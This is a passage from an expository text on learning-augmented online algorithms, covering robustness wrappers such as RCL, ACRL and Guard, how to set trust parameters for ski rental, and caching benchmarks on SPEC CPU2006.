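A model trained without the wrapper learns which actions would be best if carried out unchanged. The wrapper will change many of them, and an excellent proposal may be mediocre after the projection. Li and colleagues therefore train the model on the cost of the projected action. Standard training requires calculating how a small change in the proposal affects that cost. Because the projection has no simple formula, they derive this effect from the conditions that the projected action must satisfy.

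They tested RCL on battery management at electric car charging stations, using data from the Dutch company ElaadNL. The legacy system was ROBD, a controller from recent research that has the best competitive ratio known for this kind of problem.

| Method | Average cost relative to OPT | Worst ratio to OPT in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy controller | 1.60 | 1.73 |
| AI alone | 1.07 | 3.26 |
| RCL, δ = 60% | 1.47 | 1.77 |
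| RCL, δ = 100% | 1.11 | 1.29 |
| RCL, δ = 500% | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| RCL, δ = 100%, model trained on its own | 1.24 | 2.42 |

Training with the projection in place made a large difference at δ = 100%. The combination also had a better worst case than either the AI or the legacy controller alone, because the AI did well on some of the days that were hard for the legacy controller. When the researchers added noise to between 5% and 20% of the test cases, the AI's worst ratio rose as high as 11.7, while RCL's stayed below 3.3, within its theoretical cap of 3.46.

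But these results required very large allowances. The smallest one in the table, 60%, reduced the average cost by only 8%. The legacy controller was also easy to beat. A simple rule that minimizes each round's cost and ignores the cost of moving had an average cost of 1.20, which is lower than RCL's at 60%. An operator with a good legacy system and a 10% allowance can't expect savings like those in the table.

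### When actions change the system

RCL has to calculate the cost the legacy system would have incurred. An operator can't do this directly when actions change the system, as in the server hall discussed earlier. Yang and colleagues developed Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning (ACRL) for this situation. It keeps the wrapper's running cost within the limit described earlier, which is (1 + δ) times the legacy running cost, plus b per round.

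In place of the unknown legacy cost, ACRL uses the deviation, which the wrapper can measure. In every round, the deviation is the distance between the wrapper's action and the action the legacy policy would take in the wrapper's own current state. Γ is the most that one unit of deviation can add to the total cost of this round and all later ones. If the wrapper has an allowance D, it may deviate by at most D/Γ.

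The calculation of Γ uses Lipschitz constants, which are limits on how fast one quantity can change when another does. Suppose that one unit of change in the state or action changes the cost by at most 1, that it changes the next state by at most ½, and that it changes the legacy policy's own action by at most 1. Suppose also that the effect of a disturbance halves in every round under the legacy policy. Then

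Γ = 1 + (1 + 1) · ½ · (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 3.

The immediate effect on cost is 1, and the after-effects add up to 2.

The allowance grows by a fixed amount each round, δ times the lowest possible cost of a round plus b, and falls by Γ times each deviation. The wrapper also makes a second calculation from the costs it has observed, and uses whichever allowance is larger. Take δ = 0.1, b = 0.5 and a lowest possible cost of zero, with rounds that cost 10 under the legacy policy:

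| Start of round | What happened before | Allowance | Permitted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 11 | ten rounds of copying the legacy policy | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | one round with a deviation of 2, at a cost of 7 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 13 | one round of copying the legacy policy, at a cost of 10 | 5.8 | 1.9 |

The wrapper builds up slack by copying the legacy policy and uses it in round 11. Wu and colleagues build up a budget in the same way with the default web page. The wrapper's cost in round 11 was 7, but it is not credited with the 3 it apparently saved. Its deviation could have changed the cost by up to 2, so the legacy policy's cost is only certain to have been at least 5. If the round had cost 12 instead, the allowance in round 12 would be 5.5, because a higher observed cost raises that lower limit. ACRL therefore gives the AI less freedom than RCL, where real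 savings count in full.

Returning to the legacy policy after a deviation also rebuilds the allowance more slowly than before. Each of the first ten rounds added 1, but round 12 added 0.8 because the after-effects of the deviation make the legacy policy's cost less certain. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that once the state has drifted, returning to the baseline may not add to the budget immediately.

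Yang and colleagues measure the effect of the limit as regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy that has no limit. Part of the regret comes from learning. Over K episodes, this part grows roughly with the square root of K, so its average per episode shrinks towards zero. The other part remains however long the AI learns. If the best action is 2 units away from the legacy action and the wrapper may deviate by only 0.17, the AI's action falls short by 1.83 units, and the bound multiplies this shortfall by the most reward that one unit can be worth. The AI therefore loses little if it agrees with the legacy policy most of the time, but it can't take actions far from the legacy ones even when they are much better.

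### The carbon-aware computing test

The ACRL experiment simulates a data centre that can postpone some of its work. Each hour the AI decides how much computing to run. Its reward rises with revenue and falls with carbon emissions and sudden changes in activity. The protected cost depends on the backlog of unfinished work. The legacy policy runs as much computing as it can to keep the backlog small. Yang and colleagues built the simulation from Californian records of renewable energy and Microsoft's records of demand for cloud computing, both from 2019. They trained on the first three months and tested on the last two.

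On the worst test sequence, the legacy policy had a backlog cost of 34.95, while an AI trained only for reward had a cost of 5,015.62, over 140 times as much. The AI's average cost was 2,070.14, compared with 27.92 for the legacy policy, so the bad outcomes weren't confined to a few unlucky sequences.

The researchers also trained an AI to respect the limit on average. It did, but it broke the round-by-round limit in 27.5% of cases when δ was 2 and in 58.6% when δ was 6, while ACRL never broke it. The same projection prevented every violation even when they applied it to a randomly initialized model, though the reward was very poor. As with RCL, training with the projection in place gave better rewards than adding it after training.

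The test shows that a limit on the average doesn't protect individual runs. It is less informative about tight limits, since these values of δ permit three and seven times the legacy cost, plus 2 per round. The researchers also wrote the cost function themselves, so its constants were much easier for them to find than they would be for an operator of a real data centre.

### What happens when an assumption fails

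The guarantee still holds if the operator overestimates a Lipschitz constant, but not if the operator underestimates it. Suppose a unit of deviation can add 6 to later costs, but the operator believes it can add only 3. In round 11 the wrapper may then deviate by 3.5 units, which can add 21 to later costs when the allowance is only 10.5. The operator could not detect this mistake beforehand from the calculation.

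Logs of the legacy system are a poor source for these constants. If a controller has kept a server hall between 22 and 26 degrees for years, its log contains nothing about how steeply costs rise at 35. Even with better data, the estimate in *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) converges to the true constant only as the amount of data goes to infinity. With a finite amount, the estimate comes with a confidence level. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes guarantees that rule out every violation from finitely many samples, but these also assume a Lipschitz constant. An operator who estimates the constants from data should therefore describe the guarantee as holding with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

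ACRL also needs a legacy policy under which the effects of disturbances fade. In the example, they halve each round. If they never faded, one unit of deviation at the start of a 100-round run could add 100 to the total, and the first permitted deviation would fall from 0.17 to 0.005. If they grew by 10% a round, it would be about four millionths. In both cases the guarantee still holds if the operator knows that the effects don't fade, but the AI can barely depart from the legacy action. If the operator wrongly believes that they fade, the guarantee fails.

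The proof also requires the legacy policy's action to change gradually with the state, but many old controllers switch abruptly. A rule that starts a second chiller at 27 degrees leaves it off at 26.99 and turns it on at 27.01, and no finite Lipschitz constant describes such a jump. Yang and colleagues give rule-based cooling as a main application, but their proof doesn't cover this kind of rule unless someone first smooths its thresholds.

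Missing cost data do less harm than wrong cost data. ACRL's fixed allowance depends only on the deviations, so the wrapper can stay within its limit without any cost data. In the example, it would start round 11 with an allowance of 5.5 instead of 10.5. But higher observed costs give the wrapper more slack, so a meter that reads twice the true cost would double the slack it gains by copying the legacy policy, and the limit would no longer hold. RCL has a similar weakness if someone overstates the cost the legacy system would have incurred.

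Some newer methods require less knowledge of the system but give weaker guarantees. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) let the AI learn a model of the system while it operates. Before each action, the wrapper adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what the action would cost if the cautious policy took over afterwards. If the sum reaches a fixed budget, the cautious policy acts instead. They tested the method in simulation and on real hardware. Their guarantee limits the expected cost, with high probability, and still requires known Lipschitz constants. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also limits expected cost and states that a single run may exceed the limit. Neither method would be enough for an operator who can't tolerate one bad run.

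### A shortlist has no cap of its own

Engineers often use a simpler restriction, letting the AI choose only among options that the legacy rule has shortlisted. YouTube has a cache that works this way. The approach needs no Lipschitz constants, and it suits decisions such as cache evictions, where there is no halfway point between two actions. It rules out many absurd choices, but it doesn't by itself limit how badly the AI can do overall.

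Suppose a cache with room for three items holds A, B and C, where C is the least recently used and A the most recently used. The requests are X, B, A, repeated forever. LRU evicts C when X arrives and never misses again. Suppose instead that an AI can evict either of the two least recently used items. It evicts B to make room for X, then A to make room for B, then X to make room for A. The cache again holds A, B and C in the original order of use, and the next request is for X, so the cycle repeats. Every request is a miss, although the AI only evicts LRU's first or second choice. After 1,000 requests, the AI has 1,000 misses and LRU has 1.

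The marking rule that Dallot and colleagues use also restricts the AI to a shortlist, but that shortlist excludes every item requested in the current phase. It comes with a proof, unlike the shortlist of the two oldest items. Under this rule, the AI in this example could cause three misses before C was the only item left to evict.

A limit on how often the AI may depart from the legacy action can provide the missing cap. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds that the robustness of earlier caching methods depends on a budget for using predictions, and that those methods use predictions either too much or too little. With a better budget, the paper's randomised method has a robustness of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k plus a constant, for a cache of k items. For 100 items the sum is about 5.2. No method can improve on this by more than a constant,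 and the best earlier caps were about twice as high.

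## Set the trust parameter

Each of these wrappers has a setting, such as λ in ski rental, that someone must choose before the run. A deployer can base the choice on confidence in the predictions, but that is little help when the advisor is new.

λ can't simply follow the advisor's error, because a skier who has to decide on day 50 can't tell a season that ends that evening from one that lasts another 250 days.

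Some controllers retune λ during a run. Retuning requires a separate proof and a signal that arrives in time, such as an evicted item that soon comes back to a cache. Zhao and colleagues point out that neither a cost monitor nor a generic method for learning which expert to follow automatically gives a competitive ratio. The signal also has to be informative about the forecast. An advisor's statement that it is 95% sure arrives in time, but it can't be relied on until someone has compared such statements with outcomes.

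Without such a signal, a deployer can derive λ from a cap on the loss, an estimate of how often the advice is bad, or past instances. If each forecast comes with a tested confidence level, the deployer can also set λ separately for each forecast.

### Start from the largest acceptable loss

This method needs one number from the deployer and no data about the advisor. In ski rental, a cap of r times OPT requires 1 + 1/λ ≤ r. The smallest permitted λ is therefore 1/(r − 1), which gives a consistency of r/(r − 1).

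The cap allows a range of purchase days. Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, state that a rule stays within the cap exactly when it buys between day B/(r − 1) and day B(r − 1). For B = 100 and r = 3, that is between day 50 and day 200. Zeynali and colleagues use past data to pick a day from this range, with r equal to twice their degradation factor. Li and colleagues' prediction-specific method uses the forecast instead. For each forecast value, it finds the best consistency that the cap allows, and then the decision with the lowest worst-case ratio at that consistency.

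A cap relative to the legacy system may leave almost nothing to tune, as with the 10% allowance that confined the skier to days 100 to 119.

A more detailed forecast doesn't remove the conflict. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) considers an advisor that gives a probability for every possible season length. Keeping the extra cost to order √B under a perfect forecast means allowing at least order B log B under an arbitrarily bad one. For B = 100, ignoring constant factors, √B is 10 and B log B is about 460. A deployer who can't accept that much extra cost under a bad forecast has to accept more than order √B under a perfect one.

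### Weigh the guarantees by the chance of bad advice

If the deployer can estimate the chance q that the advice is bad, the two guarantees can be combined into one number. For the ski rental rule, the weighted bound is

(1 − q)(1 + λ) + q(1 + 1/λ) = 1 + (1 − q)λ + q/λ.

A larger λ raises the second term and lowers the third. The sum is smallest where the two effects cancel, at 1 − q = q/λ², so

λ = √(q/(1 − q)), with a weighted bound of 1 + 2√(q(1 − q)).

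*Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2023) derives this formula as a starting point for better rules. The formula applies for q up to 1/2. For larger q, λ is 1 and the skier ignores the forecast.

| Chance of bad advice, q | λ | Consistency | Robustness | Weighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.10 | 10.9 | 1.20 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 1.23 | 5.4 | 1.44 |
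| 10% | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.60 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At q = 10%, the best setting has a robustness of 4. A deployer who insists on a cap of 3 has to use λ = 1/2, which raises the weighted bound only slightly, from 1.60 to 1.65. Someone who expected bad advice twice as often would also choose λ = 1/2.

The weighted bound averages two worst cases and doesn't predict the cost. For example, suppose that B = 100 and λ = 1/3, so the skier buys on day 34 and pays 133 when the forecast is long. Out of 100 seasons, the forecast is right in 90, half of them long and half short. In five others, the forecast is long but the season ends on day 80, and in the remaining five, the forecast is short but the season lasts 150 days. The average ratio is about 1.21, far below the bound of 1.60, because the wrong forecasts raise the cost much less than they could.

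An average of ratios also differs from the ratio of total costs. If one season ends on day 34 and another lasts 500 days, this skier pays 133 in each, and the ratios are 3.9 and 1.33, which average 2.6. But the total bill is 266 against an optimum of 134, a ratio of 2. A deployer who pays for everything out of one budget will care more about the ratio of total costs.

Which forecasts count as "bad" depends on the algorithm. In ski rental, a forecast is good enough for the consistency bound whenever it falls on the correct side of B, so an advisor that is usually 20 days off can still have a small q. For a brittle algorithm, any error counts as bad, so q is close to 1 and the formula implies ignoring the advisor.

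Underestimating q does more harm than overestimating it. A deployer who believes that q is 1% sets λ to 0.1. If q is actually 10%, the weighted bound is 2.09, which is worse than the bound of 2 that the break-even rule gives without an advisor. A deployer who believes that q is 10% when it is actually 1% has a bound of 1.36 instead of 1.20.

Some ways of mixing advice with a fallback give this calculation nothing to work with. Pokou (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Online Allocation Under Unreliable Advice*, scores each option as a weighted average of the advisor's estimate and a conservative one. The bound on the total loss is proportional to

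(1 − w) · (advisor's average error) + w · (fallback's average error),

where w is the weight of the fallback. This is a straight line in w, so the minimum is always at one end, and the bound never favours a genuine mixture. Unless w is 1, the bound also keeps growing with the advisor's error. In Pokou's test on film ratings, mixing made little difference. With deliberately biased advice and no added noise, it raised the reward from 71.4% to 72.1% of the optimum, and with heavy random noise it changed almost nothing.

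### Decide how much the worst outcomes count

Angelopoulos and colleagues keep the cap r and choose the purchase day within the permitted range according to the deployer's attitude to risk. One of their measures compares each rule with an ideal skier who knows the length of the season but must respect the cap. The deployer can give some forecast errors, such as small ones, more weight than others. If all errors count equally and are unbounded, the break-even rule minimizes the largest gap to the ideal.

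Their other measure is conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. When that share is 100%, the measure equals the expected cost, and as the share shrinks, it approaches the highest possible cost. The calculation needs a probability distribution for the season length.

For example, take B = 100 and a cap of 3, with a 70% chance that the season lasts 60 days and a 30% chance that it lasts 300.

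| Purchase day | Bill, 60 days | Bill, 300 days | Average bill | Average of the worst half | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 149 | 149 | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| 61 | 60 | 160 | 90 | 120 | 160 |

Someone who looks at the average cost or the worst half of outcomes buys on day 61. Someone who looks only at the worst 10% buys on day 50, which costs 59 more on average and saves 11 in a long season. Day 61 is also the cautious choice when judged by the ratio of cost to the optimum, because its worst ratio is 1.6, while buying on day 50 costs almost 2.5 times the optimum if the season is short. A risk-averse deployer therefore can't choose the setting without first deciding whether the risk is a large bill or a large ratio.

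In a simulation with B = 10 and a cap of 5, the rules based on tail risk had average ratios of 1.34 to 1.37. Three versions of the ski rental rule that Benomar and Perchet analysed had ratios of 1.68 to 2.22. The comparison favours the new rules because they used the information that the true season length was within 90% of the forecast, while the older ones used only the forecast.

The attitude to risk made more difference when the task was to sell a single item at one of a series of prices. Basing the rule on the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the worst 90% reduced the average profit from 35.8 to 27.5, but improved the average ratio of the highest price to the seller's price from 9.8 to 6.0.

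### Learn the setting from past instances

After an instance ends, the error is known, and the deployer can calculate what the bound would have been at every value of λ. Khodak, Talwalkar and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions*, use this to learn λ over a series of instances. One of their examples is a machine that shares its time among n jobs of unknown length and tries to minimize the sum of their completion times. For a total forecast error of η, the ratio to OPT is at most

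min{ (1 + 2η/n)/(1 − λ), 2/λ }.

Their method draws λ at random for each instance. For each value of λ, it adds up the bounds that value would have given on all earlier instances, and it is exponentially more likely to draw values with lower totals.

The guarantee limits regret, which here is the total of the bounds minus the total for the best single λ in hindsight. If the average error per job never exceeds E, the expected regret after T instances is at most

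9E · (1 + √((T/2) · ln T)).

With E = 1, this is 1.46 per instance after 100 instances, 0.19 after 10,000 and 0.02 after a million. Since sharing the machine equally without forecasts has a ratio of 2, the guarantee means little before several thousand instances. It can therefore help a busy job scheduler, which reaches that number quickly, but not someone who builds one power station a decade.

Learning the forecast and λ together takes much longer. For ski rental with seasons of up to 400 days and skis that cost up to 100, the bound on the average excess cost falls to 10 a season only after about 1.4 million seasons. Actual learning could be much faster, since this bound covers the worst possible sequence. In a version where the skier can buy at any moment, the guarantee also requires that season lengths don't cluster too closely. If many seasons end at almost the same moment, buying just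 before rather than just after it changes the total cost sharply, and the learner can't find a good time to buy.

These results don't require the instances to be random draws from a fixed distribution. They do require one value of λ to suit most instances, because they compare the learner with the best fixed λ. If the advisor is excellent on weekdays and useless at weekends, the best fixed λ may be poor on both, and the results only guarantee that the learner will match it. The regret is also measured on the bound, not the actual cost. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that the best setting for the bound isn't always the best for the actual cost.

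The method allows a very small λ. In the scheduling example, a λ of 0.05 gives a robustness of 40. A deployer who needs a cap on every instance should therefore fix the permitted range first and let the learner choose within it, as Zeynali and colleagues do. In this example, a cap of 5 requires λ to be at least 0.4.

### Let each forecast carry its own confidence

A single λ treats a forecast that is almost certain and one that is little better than a guess in the same way. Many models can supply a confidence with each forecast, and Sun and colleagues use it to choose the purchase day. Their deterministic rule takes a forecast and the chance q that this particular forecast is wrong:

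- if the forecast is below B, buy on day B;
- if it is above about 1.62 · B, buy on day B · √(q/(1 − q)), or on day B if q is above 1/2;
- in between, compare that early purchase with renting until the forecast day and then buying, and take the option with the lower weighted bound.

With B = 100 and q = 10%, the rule works out as follows:

| Forecast | Purchase day | Weighted bound |
|---|---|---|
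| 60 days | 100 | 1.1 |
| 120 days | 120 | 1.3 |
| 300 days | 33 | 1.6 |

The simple formula had a bound of 1.6 for every forecast. Sun and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule has a lower weighted bound than theirs. Even weak advice can lower the bound. If a forecast of 60 days is wrong 60% of the time, their rule has a bound of 1.6, whereas the simple formula would discard the forecast and have a bound of 2.

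The same approach works when the forecast is an interval. Conformal prediction can turn the output of almost any model into an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the interval is 80 to 120 days, the rule rents until day 120 and has a bound of 1.3. An interval of 40 to 250 days is too wide to be useful, so the rule reverts to the break-even day and a bound of 2.

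Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, ask the advisor for a probability instead. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that of all the seasons to which it gives an 80% chance of being long, 80% turn out long. Let v be the forecast probability that the season lasts longer than B, and let α be the largest gap between any forecast probability and the true frequency. The skier then

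- rents for B days if v is at most (4 + 3α)/5;
- otherwise rents for B · √((1 − v + α)/(v + α)) days and then buys.

For a perfectly calibrated advisor, α is 0. With B = 100, this gives:

| Chance of a long season, v | Days of renting | Bound on expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 100 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 33 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 10 | 1.2 |

The row for 90% matches the earlier calculation for q = 10%. The skier still waits at 80% because v is the only information available, and the remaining 20% of seasons could all end just after an early purchase. The expected ratio never exceeds 1.8, and for every v, Shen and colleagues construct a case where no deterministic rule does better than this bound.

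These are averages, and they hold only if the probabilities are right. With α = 0 and v = 1, the skier buys at once, so there is no cap at all. A positive α creates one because it keeps the skier from buying before day B · √(α/(1 + α)). For α below 1/3, the robustness is

1 + √((1 + α)/α).

Shen and colleagues note that a deployer can add a safety margin by entering a larger α than the measured one. A cap of 4, for example, requires α = 1/8. At v = 95%, the skier then rents for 40 days instead of 23. If the advisor is in fact perfectly calibrated, the bound on the expected ratio rises from 1.44 to 1.51, a small increase in return for the cap.

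They also argue that probabilities can be more useful than intervals when outcomes vary widely. If 60% of seasons last 40 days and 40% last 250, a skier given a 90% interval that covers both lengths follows the break-even rule, with an expected ratio of 1.4. By their theorem, the calibrated rule has a lower ratio if the mean squared error of its probabilities is below 0.04. But a model that always predicts 40% has an error of 0.24 and leads to the same purchase day as the interval. The advantage therefore depends on data that help distinguish the two kinds of season, and such data could often narrow the intervals too.

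A test on bicycle hire in New York compared methods for choosing between paying by the minute and buying a day pass. The calibrated rule often had the lowest average ratio across a range of break-even points. The researchers had only anonymous single rides, so they couldn't test the real decision, which depends on how much a person will ride in a day.

The same idea applies to a laboratory deciding which patients' cases to examine first. Earlier work sorted cases into "probably urgent" and "probably not" and ordered each group at random. Calibrated probabilities make it possible to rank cases within each group. The reduction in the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs depends on how much the probabilities vary within each group. If half of 100 cases are in the urgent group and their probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound on wrongly ordered pairs falls by about 12, out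 of 4,950 pairs. On records of 110,204 hospital admissions, using the finer probabilities for sepsis consistently lowered delay costs.

A wrapper can learn from experience how far to trust the stated confidence when nobody knows this in advance. Sun and colleagues group similar confidence statements and run a separate learner for each group, which works if similar statements go with similar costs. In ski rental, the average regret shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of seasons, so halving it takes about eight times as many seasons. In their simulation, a fixed rule that treated the stated confidence as accurate did best at first. The learner overtook it later because the fixed rule was designed for worse seasons than those in the simulation. A learner that ignored the confidence statements hardly improved on the fixed rule.

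### How the chosen trust goes wrong

Calibration measured on one set of data may not hold on another. Conformal intervals also depend on past and future cases being interchangeable, and Sun and colleagues warn that the intervals can be imprecise when the cases aren't. Suppose an advisor gives a 99% chance of a long season, and the skier, using α = 0, buys after 10 days. If conditions have changed and only 70% of such seasons are now long, the skier can't tell from the advisor's stated confidence, which is still 99%. The expected ratio can then reach 4.1, compared with the promised 1.2 and the 1.7 that the break-even rule would have had. With a safety margin of α = 1/15, which corresponds to a cap of 5, the expected ratio would be at most 2.3.

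Tuning on past data also fails if the data contain no bad episode, because the estimate of q is then zero and the formula sets λ to zero, which removes the cap. But after 50 good forecasts in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on q is still almost 6%. Using that limit as q gives a λ of about 1/4 and a cap of 5. After 300 good forecasts, the limit is about 1% and the cap is 11. These figures assume that bad forecasts occur independently. If they come in clusters, for instance after a sensor fails, 300 good forecasts from one quiet month may contain little more information than a single one.

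A learner can also drift towards full trust during a long run of good forecasts and then return to caution too slowly when the forecasts become bad. In the scheduling example, after 1,000 instances with perfect forecasts, the total of the bounds is about 657 lower for λ = 0.01 than for λ = 0.4. If the average error then rises to 5 per job, the bound per instance is 11.1 at λ = 0.01 and 5 at λ = 0.4, so it takes about 108 bad instances before λ = 0.4 has the lower total. The regret guarantee still holds during those instances, because λ = 0.01 remains the better of the two over the whole period.

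Giving less weight to old instances makes the learner react faster but also forget rare failures sooner. With or without this change in weighting, someone who controls the advisor could exploit the learner by supplying good advice until the wrapper relies on it. A lower limit on λ protects against this, provided the deployer derives the limit from the largest acceptable loss and doesn't relax it because the advisor has been doing well.

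## Evidence from caching

Researchers have proved caps for caching and tested wrappers on real request logs, but the proofs and the tests lead to very different estimates of how much a bad advisor could hurt performance.

### LRU, Marker and their worst cases

Suppose a cache has room for 16 items and a program loops over 17. LRU always evicts the item the program will request next, so every request is a miss. Belády's rule, which uses knowledge of future requests, misses only one request in 16. For a cache of k items, LRU's competitive ratio is exactly k. No deterministic rule has a lower ratio, because an adversary who knows the rule can always request the item the rule has just evicted.

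Marker, the classical version of the random marking described earlier, avoids this by evicting a random unmarked item on each miss. It marks an item whenever a request for it arrives. If every cached item is already marked when a miss occurs, Marker first clears the marks and starts a new phase. In the loop over 17 items, it misses about 3.4 of every 16 requests on average.

Marker's competitive ratio is at most 2H_k − 1, where H_k is the k-th harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For a cache of k = 16 items, H_k is about 3.38, so Marker's ratio is at most about 5.8, compared with 16 for LRU. Without advice, no rule, even a randomized one, can have a ratio below H_k.

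### Guard protects an item only after a mistake

Perfect advice can bring the ratio down to 1, but a wrapper that follows advice blindly has no upper bound on its ratio, as in the example of the two-item cache with 1,001 misses. One fix is to add the advice to Marker and let the advisor choose only among unmarked items. But Marker protects every item as soon as the program requests it, even if the program will never need it again. The wrapper therefore sometimes can't evict the item that the optimal algorithm would evict, and its consistency can't be better than 2.

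Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency*, protect an item only when there is evidence that evicting it was a mistake. Their wrapper, Guard, works as follows:

1. At the start of a phase, put every item in the cache on a list of old items. An item leaves the list when a request for it arrives or when Guard evicts it.
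2. On a miss, check whether Guard evicted the missing item earlier in the same phase. If not, let the advisor choose which unprotected item to evict.
3. If it did, evict a random item from the list instead, and protect the returning item until the phase ends.
4. If the list is empty when a miss occurs, remove all protection and start a new phase before doing anything else.

In the earlier example of a shortlist without a cap, where a cache holds A, B and C and the requests are X, B, A, repeated forever, the AI missed every request. With Guard and the same advisor, the run can go like this:

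| Request | What Guard does | Cache afterwards | Old items still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | starts a phase; the advisor evicts B | A, C, X | A, C |
| B | detects the mistake; evicts A at random; protects B | C, X, B | C |
| A | detects the mistake; evicts C; protects A | X, B, A | none |
| X, B, A, … | nothing, because every request is now a hit | X, B, A | none |

If the random choice in the second row had fallen on C, Guard would have had only two misses. On average it has 2.5.

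Guard can detect mistakes this way because Belády's rule evicts the item whose next request is latest. When the advisor follows the rule, the program needs every other item in the cache sooner, so the list of old items is empty by the time the evicted item is requested again, and a new phase begins. If the evicted item is requested while an old item is still on the list, evicting that old item would have been better.

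With perfect advice, Guard therefore never protects anything and follows the advisor exactly, so its consistency is 1. The advice only needs to be a correct yes-or-no label for whether the optimum would evict the item before its next request, not a full forecast of request times.

### Where Guard's cap comes from

An item is new in a phase if it is requested during that phase but wasn't in the cache when the phase began. Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum has at least half as many misses as there are new items, counted over all phases.

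A new item can set off a chain of misses. It displaces an old item, which displaces another old item when the program requests it again, and so on. The random choice keeps these chains short because it often picks an item that the program needs only late in the phase or not at all. On average, Guard evicts at most H_{k−1} + 1 items for each new item. There are at most two new items for each miss of the optimum, so the robustness is at most 2H_{k−1} + 2.

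Chen and colleagues usually state this bound as 2H_k + 2, which is slightly higher. For 16 items, it gives 8.76 instead of 8.64. Their paper also contains a simpler proof of a looser bound, 2H_k + 6, so a buyer should check which constant a vendor is quoting. Some request sequences reach 2H_{k−1} + 2, so only a different algorithm, such as the 2026 paging method described earlier, can have a lower cap.

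### What the insurance costs on real programs

Chłędowski and colleagues ran the first broad test of caching wrappers in 2021. Earlier experiments were small and used simple predictors on data from other problems. The new test used recorded memory requests from 13 programs in SPEC CPU2006, a standard processor benchmark. The processor cache in the test is divided into many separate sets that each hold 16 items, so k is 16.

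The advisor was Parrot, a neural network that learns to imitate Belády's rule. The researchers trained one version on all of a program's training data and another on only the first 1%, to see what happens when the advisor is poor. The best wrapper was one of the simplest, a deterministic switch between Parrot and Marker. The table gives misses relative to the optimum for three of the programs.

| Program and training data | LRU | Marker | Parrot alone | Parrot with switching |
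|---|---|---|---|---|
| astar, all | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| cactusADM, all | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| bzip, all | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.64 | 1.66 |
| cactusADM, 1% | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| bzip, 1% | 1.88 | 1.96 | 2.85 | 2.00 |

The wrapper added only 1% to 2% to the number of misses when Parrot did well, and it prevented most of the extra misses when Parrot did badly. On bzip with 1% of the training data, Parrot alone had 52% more misses than LRU, but with the wrapper it had 6% more. Chłędowski and colleagues call this "cheap worst-case insurance", a fair description for these programs. With 1% of the training data, Parrot did worse than Marker on five of the 13 programs, so the protection was often needed.

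Switching at random in small steps has a better theoretical bound than switching all at once, but it did worse in the test because it took longer to settle on the better system. Its ratio was 1.14 on astar and 2.32 on bzip with the badly trained advisor.

PredictiveMarker, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's 2018 method, builds the advice into Marker. Its ratio on astar was 1.50, while its advisor alone had a ratio of 1.14. It kept its worst-case guarantee but lost almost all the benefit of the advice.

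These advisors failed because they had too little data. Nobody tried to mislead the wrapper, so the 6% observed on bzip is not an upper limit.

### Guard on the same programs

Guard came later, and Chen and colleagues tested it on the same 13 programs. LRU had an average ratio of 1.478 and Marker had 1.394. One advisor was LRB, a learned policy originally designed for web content. It predicts whether the optimal policy would keep an item until its next request. PLECO and POPU are simple statistical predictors based on past requests.

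| Advisor | Alone | With switching to Marker | With Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLECO | 1.404 | 1.294 | 1.226 |
| POPU | 1.261 | 1.233 | 1.203 |
| LRB | 1.281 | 1.259 | 1.171 |
| Parrot | 1.363 | 1.315 | 1.338 |

With LRB as the advisor, Guard had 9% fewer misses than LRB alone and 21% fewer than LRU, so its protection against bad advice did not worsen average performance. This is probably because Guard corrects individual mistakes as they occur, while a switching wrapper reacts only after many mistakes have accumulated.

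Guard didn't always do best. Plain switching had a lower average than Guard with Parrot. On a dataset of New York bicycle hire trips, with PLECO as the advisor, Guard had a ratio of 1.900. This was better than PLECO alone, at 2.277, but slightly worse than the other five wrappers and advice-based methods in the comparison.

The averages also depend heavily on one program, sphinx3, which accounts for about 40% of LRU's average excess over the optimum. Belády's rule has a hit rate of 74.8% on sphinx3 and LRU has 12.7%, so LRU's ratio is about 3.5. Chen and colleagues report a second average, which rescales each program so that the optimum scores 0 and LRU scores 1. On that scale Parrot alone scores 1.006, no better than LRU, and Guard does better than switching with Parrot too. The choice of average can change which method looks best, so an operator should ask for the results on each program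 or location.

### What a cap of 8.8 is worth

For a cache of 16 items, the theorem caps Guard's misses at 8.76 times the optimum, while LRU's measured average was 1.478 times the optimum. An operator who had only the theorem would have to allow for almost six times the current number of misses, although Guard averaged fewer misses than LRU in the tests.

No eviction rule could have exceeded Guard's cap on these 13 programs. Even on bzip, the program with the most avoidable misses, the optimum misses 19.2% of requests, so a cache that missed every request would have a ratio of only 5.2. The good results are therefore evidence about Guard's design, and they neither support nor undermine the theorem.

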